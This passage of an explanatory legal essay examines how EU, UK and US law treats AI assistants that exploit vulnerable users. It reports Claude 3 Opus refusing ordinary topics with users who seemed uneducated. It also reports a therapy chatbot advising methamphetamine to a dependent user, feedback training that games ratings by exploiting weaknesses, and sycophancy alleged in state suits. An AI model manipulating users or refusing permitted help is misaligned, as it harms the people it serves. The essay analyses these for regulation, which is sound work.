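Williams and colleagues' therapy chatbot shows how these conditions might apply. It told a man to take methamphetamine, but only when his profile described him as too dependent on the chatbot.

The harm in that conversation is obviously significant. The difference between the replies also suggests that the chatbot was responding to the man's dependence, although someone would still have to show that its advice was likely to change what he did. The researchers hadn't told the chatbot to target anyone, but that wouldn't rule out a violation, because the Commission accepts that a system can have an implicit objective of its own.

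The ban would most likely not apply, because gullibility and dependence on a chatbot aren't on its list of vulnerabilities. The man might be protected if his addiction counted as a disability, or if his dependence resulted from one, but both points are uncertain. The ban would be even less likely to cover the version of the chatbot that targeted people who liked red, unless liking red happened to be a close proxy for something like old age.

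The AI Act's ban on manipulation, Article 5(1)(a), fits this chatbot better. It covers "purposefully manipulative" and deceptive techniques, whoever the victim is. Despite the word "purposefully", the Commission reads the ban as covering systems that learn to manipulate people without anyone intending it. According to its guidelines, this can happen when manipulative techniques "game" training on human feedback. The guidelines also describe a well-being chatbot that exploits individual weaknesses and leads some users into dangerous exercise. Even if the provider meant to promote health, it would break the law if it hadn't taken appropriate measures to prevent the harm.

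However, Article 5(1)(a) requires proof that the technique appreciably impaired the user's ability to make an informed decision. It also wouldn't apply if the manipulation was incidental and the provider had taken appropriate precautions. A developer who tests for targeting and tries to remove it therefore has a much better defence than one who doesn't test. Since Williams and colleagues published their results in 2024, it has been hard for a developer to argue that this effect of feedback training was unforeseeable.

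### Judging a practice by the people it reaches

European consumer law protects some people whom Article 5(1)(b) does not cover. The test in the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 is normally a practice's likely effect on an average consumer, who is reasonably well informed and careful. If a company directs the practice at a particular group, the test is the likely effect on an average member of that group.

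The directive has another rule for practices that reach everyone but are likely to distort only the decisions of an especially vulnerable group. The group must be clearly identifiable, and its members must be vulnerable because of infirmity, age or credulity. If the company could reasonably have foreseen the effect, a court must judge the practice from the perspective of an average member of the group. "Credulity" describes the gullible users in the feedback-training experiments better than any of the vulnerabilities listed in the AI Act.

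For example, suppose a companion chatbot asks every user to stay when they try to leave, and this persuades 60% of users with dementia but only 2% of other users. The plea looks harmless under the ordinary test because it hardly affects the average user. It would look much worse if judged by its effect on the average user with dementia. A paired test of the chatbot's replies would find no difference, because the chatbot treats everyone the same.

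The European Commission notes that the average-consumer test isn't statistical, so courts don't need proof that a practice misled a certain share of people. The practice only has to be likely to affect a decision, and the harm needn't be significant. In separate guidance from 2021, the Commission treats the directive's list of vulnerabilities as examples and suggests that a court could judge highly personalised practices from the perspective of a single person.

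The directive also prohibits aggressive practices. One sign of aggression is that a company knowingly exploits a misfortune serious enough to impair someone's judgement. This could cover a widow who has told an assistant about her husband's death, but it's unclear whether the company operating the assistant "knows" something that appears only in the assistant's memory. Britain replaced its version of the directive in April 2025, and its new law recognises that people can be vulnerable because of their circumstances, as well as their age, health or credulity.

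In 1983, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) set out a similar test for deception. A claim or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. When a company targets a specific audience, the FTC considers the effect on a reasonable member of that audience. Its policy statement gives the example of terminally ill people, who may be especially susceptible to exaggerated claims about a cure.

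The FTC doesn't consider a claim deceptive just because a few people misunderstand it. Its policy statement quotes an earlier decision that the name "Danish pastry" isn't deceptive even though "a few misguided souls" may believe that all of it comes from Denmark. If an assistant made a dubious claim to everyone and only 2% of users believed it, the operator could use this argument in its defence. But if the assistant had learned to make the claim only to those 2%, they would be the audience, and the argument would be much weaker. Personalisation can therefore make deception easier to prove, if investigators can find out who received the claim.

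Flattery and emotional pressure often contain no false claim, but the FTC can still treat them as unfair practices if they cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits. In September 2025, the agency ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI's developer, to provide information about how their companion chatbots affect children and teenagers.

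### Abusive financial practices

American financial law comes closest to the philosophers' idea of exploitation. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 bans "abusive" practices by companies that provide consumer financial products. A practice is abusive if it seriously interferes with a customer's understanding of a product's terms. It is also abusive to take unreasonable advantage of any of the following:

- a customer's lack of understanding of the product's risks, costs or conditions
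- a customer's inability to protect their own interests
- a customer's reasonable reliance on the company to act in their interests

People who lack understanding correspond to the unsophisticated consumers in Bar-Gill and Sunstein's theory. Inability to protect one's interests could also cover someone who understands a loan but has no other way to pay for insulin. Reasonable reliance could cover people who trust an assistant as an impartial adviser, whatever their income or education.

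A regulator could argue, without a comparison group, that it was abusive for an assistant to promote payday lenders to users in financial trouble, as most models did in the earlier experiment. The regulator would have to show that the company gained an advantage, such as a commission, and that taking it was unreasonable. It would be harder to show that the law covers a general assistant at all. A lender's own chatbot is clearly part of a financial service, but a general assistant that occasionally recommends a loan may not be.

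### Britain's Consumer Duty

Britain's Consumer Duty is the closest legal counterpart to an evaluation of whether an AI assistant harms some groups of users more than others. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the country's financial regulator, began applying it in July 2023 to products then on sale and in July 2024 to older products no longer sold. Firms must act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, which includes avoiding foreseeable harm and supporting customers' financial objectives. They must also monitor those outcomes, check whether any group of customers fares worse than others, and deal with problems they find. A firm's board must review the results at least once a year.

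The FCA wants firms to pay particular attention to vulnerable customers, meaning people whose personal circumstances make them especially susceptible to harm. It names four sources of vulnerability: poor health, life events such as bereavement, low resilience to financial or emotional shocks, and low capability, such as poor numeracy. This definition covers many people who fall outside both discrimination law and Article 5(1)(b).

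Suppose a bank's assistant advises 10,000 customers about overdrafts, and the bank counts how many later pay fees they could have avoided:

| Customers | Number | Paid avoidable fees | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recently bereaved | 1,000 | 120 | 12% |
| Others | 9,000 | 360 | 4% |
| All | 10,000 | 480 | 4.8% |

The overall rate of 4.8% doesn't show the eight-point gap, but the Duty requires the bank to look for it and find out why it exists, even if nobody intended it. The assistant may have learned that grieving people question its advice less, or it may give everyone the same advice and bereaved customers forget to act on it.

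The Duty doesn't require identical outcomes, and levelling down wouldn't satisfy it, because the bank would be causing foreseeable harm to more people.

The size of the gap still depends on how customers are grouped. The FCA's surveys have found that about half of British adults have at least one characteristic of vulnerability. If the bank in the example put 5,000 customers, including all the bereaved ones, into a single "vulnerable" category, the rate in that category would be 5.6%, compared with 4% for everyone else, and the gap would shrink from 8 percentage points to 1.6.

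Customers can complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service, but they can't sue a firm just for breaching the Duty. The Duty covers only financial firms. A company could offer one assistant for budgeting and another for companionship, and have to monitor outcomes by group only for the budgeting assistant.

### The state lawsuits against OpenAI

American states are using general consumer law against chatbot companies. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026) describes Kentucky's case against Character.AI as the first that a state has brought over an AI chatbot. Kentucky alleges that the service's human-like design and inadequate safeguards exposed minors to physical and mental harm.

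Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on June 1, 2026. In *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, the Florida Attorney General's Office accuses them of knowingly marketing ChatGPT to the public, including children, while concealing serious risks and suppressing internal safety warnings. According to *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*, by the privacy group EPIC, the state wants the court to stop OpenAI from misrepresenting ChatGPT as safe and to restrict the company's use of minors' data, among other remedies. EPIC supports the view that existing consumer law applies to AI.

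On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed eight more suits against OpenAI in state courts. The cases are separate, but Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, report that the states coordinated them, share the same lawyers and used long identical passages. The states mainly allege that OpenAI advertised harmful products as safe. Zweifel-Keegan explains that they base this charge on their laws against unfair and deceptive trade practices.

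Some allegations in the complaints come close to selective exploitation. According to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026), the complaints accuse ChatGPT of preying on teenagers and vulnerable people while seeming agreeable and compassionate. Arizona alleges that the chatbot encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from telling parents or friends. Bernard and Hendrix write that the states also cite sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI tried to increase engagement and make users dependent.

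The states want courts to order changes to ChatGPT and stronger protection for users, along with civil penalties and damages (Xinhua, *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks*, 2026). OpenAI says it has "industry-leading age-specific protections", including parental controls and break reminders (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). It also says that no system can be perfect and that it wants to work with states on rules for the whole industry. Fortune notes that all the alleged incidents may predate the teenage version of ChatGPT, introduced in August 2026. The states reply that it is far from clear that the current version is less dangerous.

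The allegations are unproven. To win on deception, the states have to show that OpenAI's safety claims were likely to mislead people, but they don't need to prove a gap between groups. Harm rates for each group could still be important evidence. If a company tells parents that its assistant is safe, the relevant figure is the harm rate for teenagers, and a low rate across all users could be misleading.

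*Florida Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT* explains that Florida can seek up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, meaning one where the company knew or should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive. An internal study showing that distressed users got worse advice could show that the company knew. Avoiding such a study is also risky, because the definition covers what the company should have known.

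Other cases may follow. In June 2026, OpenAI said it was cooperating with an investigation by a coalition of state attorneys general, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026). ConsumerAffairs' *States are probing OpenAI's impact on children and vulnerable users* reports that the investigation covers whether ChatGPT's design encourages excessive use and whether its safeguards adequately protect children and other people at risk. California sued OpenAI in November, but according to ABC News' *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards* (2026), the suit concerns how OpenAI develops its models, not particular groups of users.

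### Rules for companion chatbots

Some states have also written rules for companion chatbots. New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires operators to have a procedure for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring users to crisis services. Operators must also remind users at least every three hours of continued use that they aren't talking to a human.

California's Senate Bill 243, which took effect on January 1, 2026, also requires a procedure for handling suicidal thoughts. If an operator knows a user is a minor, the chatbot must suggest a break at least every three hours, and the operator must take reasonable measures to keep the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images. People injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

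These laws regulate visible features, which are easier to check than exploitation. A regulator can test whether a reminder appears after three hours, but a chatbot could show every reminder and still flatter lonely users into staying. An early version of the California bill would have required operators to take reasonable steps to prevent chatbots from giving unpredictable rewards or encouraging people to use them more, but legislators removed that requirement. From July 2027, operators must report how often they refer users to crisis services, but not whether the chatbot handles crises worse for some groups than others.

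Some federal proposals would exclude minors instead of regulating how chatbots treat them. The GUARD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025, proposed banning companion chatbots for minors.

### Advertising to minors

Advertising gives an operator a direct reason to influence what users buy. *Monetizing Intelligence* (Ji, Xu and Feng, 2026) cites OpenAI's report in August 2026 that ChatGPT's advertisements were earning at a rate of $1 billion a year. The paper also describes the Youth AI Privacy Act, a bill from Senator Edward Markey that would ban chatbots from showing advertisements to minors. Markey has asked seven AI companies about their safeguards for advertising.

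When OpenAI announced its advertising test in January 2026, it said it wouldn't show advertisements to users who said they were under 18 or whom it predicted to be minors. A legal ban would require every company to adopt such a policy, but any company that relied on age prediction would still show advertisements to minors its system mistook for adults. Testing compliance would require measuring the share of minors the system correctly identifies, as well as checking that those minors see no advertisements.

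Ji and colleagues offer an economic argument against banning advertising altogether. In their model, advertising makes a chatbot less useful but can pay for better service to people who wouldn't otherwise get any. Under some conditions, consumers as a whole do better with a limit on advertising than with a ban or no restriction. But the model assumes that consumers know how much they value the service and choose the plan that suits them best. This is doubtful for children, and the argument has little bearing on a ban that covers only advertising to them.

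### The planned Digital Fairness Act

The EU is preparing a broader consumer law, the Digital Fairness Act. The plan follows a 2024 review in which the European Commission found that existing law didn't deal well enough with addictive design, manipulative interfaces and personalised marketing that exploits people's weaknesses. The Commission consulted the public from July to October 2025 and scheduled a formal proposal for the last quarter of 2026. The European Parliament and the member states would then have to agree on the text before it could become law.

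The main questions for AI assistants are whether the act will cover temporary and emotional weaknesses such as loneliness, and whether it will require companies to look for harm themselves. A duty like Britain's would give regulators evidence about groups of users that they now have to obtain through investigations.

### The evidence each law requires

| Law | Gap between groups | Harm | Design or knowledge |
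|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5(1)(b) | Not required, but can help prove exploitation | Significant harm, actual or likely | Not required, but knowledge can turn biased treatment into exploitation |
| EU unfair-practices law, vulnerable groups | The practice must be likely to distort only that group's decisions | No minimum level | The company could have foreseen the effect |
| FTC deception test | Not required | A claim likely to mislead people about something important | Intent not required |
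| US ban on abusive financial practices | Not required | The company took unreasonable advantage | Intent not required |
| UK Consumer Duty | The firm must look for gaps | Firms must avoid foreseeable harm | What the firm should have foreseen |
| California's companion chatbot law | Not required | Injury to the person suing | Some duties apply only to known minors |

Under several of these laws, one identifiable victim can be enough to establish a violation, so they can protect someone with an unusual combination of vulnerabilities whom a comparison of groups would miss. But a single conversation is poor evidence of why the assistant behaved as it did. An assistant that gives harmful replies at random in 2% of conversations will do so in about 20,000 of every million, and some of those users will be lonely or in debt. A paired test could show whether the user's vulnerability contributed to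 the harm.

An email ordering engineers to target lonely users would be damning evidence of design, but training on feedback can produce the same behaviour without any such email. In that case, the closest thing to evidence of a decision is the operator's records of what it measured and what it did about the results.

### Vagueness and paternalism

Critics complain that companies can't know in advance what these laws prohibit. FPF finds that the AI Act's two bans combine a high threshold with some "highly subjective" elements. Regulators could easily disagree about whether an assistant's influence was "material" or the resulting harm "significant". Critics could make the same complaint about "unreasonable advantage" in American financial law. Vague rules can deter companies from offering useful products, especially small companies that can't afford much legal advice.

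The usual reply is that broad standards are normal in law and become clearer through cases and guidance. Courts have long decided whether drivers took "reasonable" care without a list of every careless act. A precise list can also leave people out. The AI Act's list of vulnerabilities is fairly definite, which is partly why it omits lonely people. A trained assistant could get around a precise list particularly easily, even if nobody intended it to, because training can lead it to exploit any weakness that raises its ratings, whether or not that weakness is listed.

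This reply doesn't help a company that has to release a product before any court has interpreted the rules. Regulators could help by describing tests they would accept as evidence of reasonable care, such as comparing harm rates with and without common vulnerability cues.

Critics say these laws are paternalistic and treat adults as unable to run their own lives. A lonely man may know that his chatbot flatters him and enjoy it anyway. Companies that fear liability might also make their assistants refuse to discuss money with poor people or medicine with anyone who seems depressed, much as Claude 3 Opus refused to discuss ordinary subjects with users who seemed uneducated.

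Defenders of these laws can answer that most of them restrict companies and leave users free to choose. The AI Act, for example, doesn't stop a lonely man from talking to a chatbot all night. The European Commission also distinguishes exploitation from lawful persuasion, which is open about its aims and gives people accurate information. The Commission doesn't object to a warm, engaging companion app if the app isn't likely to cause serious harm or unhealthy dependence.

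The answer is more convincing for a hidden sales commission than for flattery that a user knowingly enjoys. It is also less convincing for outright bans, such as the one proposed in the GUARD Act. Few people object to protecting children from choices they aren't ready to make, but enforcing such a ban requires companies to identify children, and some adults will have to prove their age to keep a chatbot they are entitled to use.
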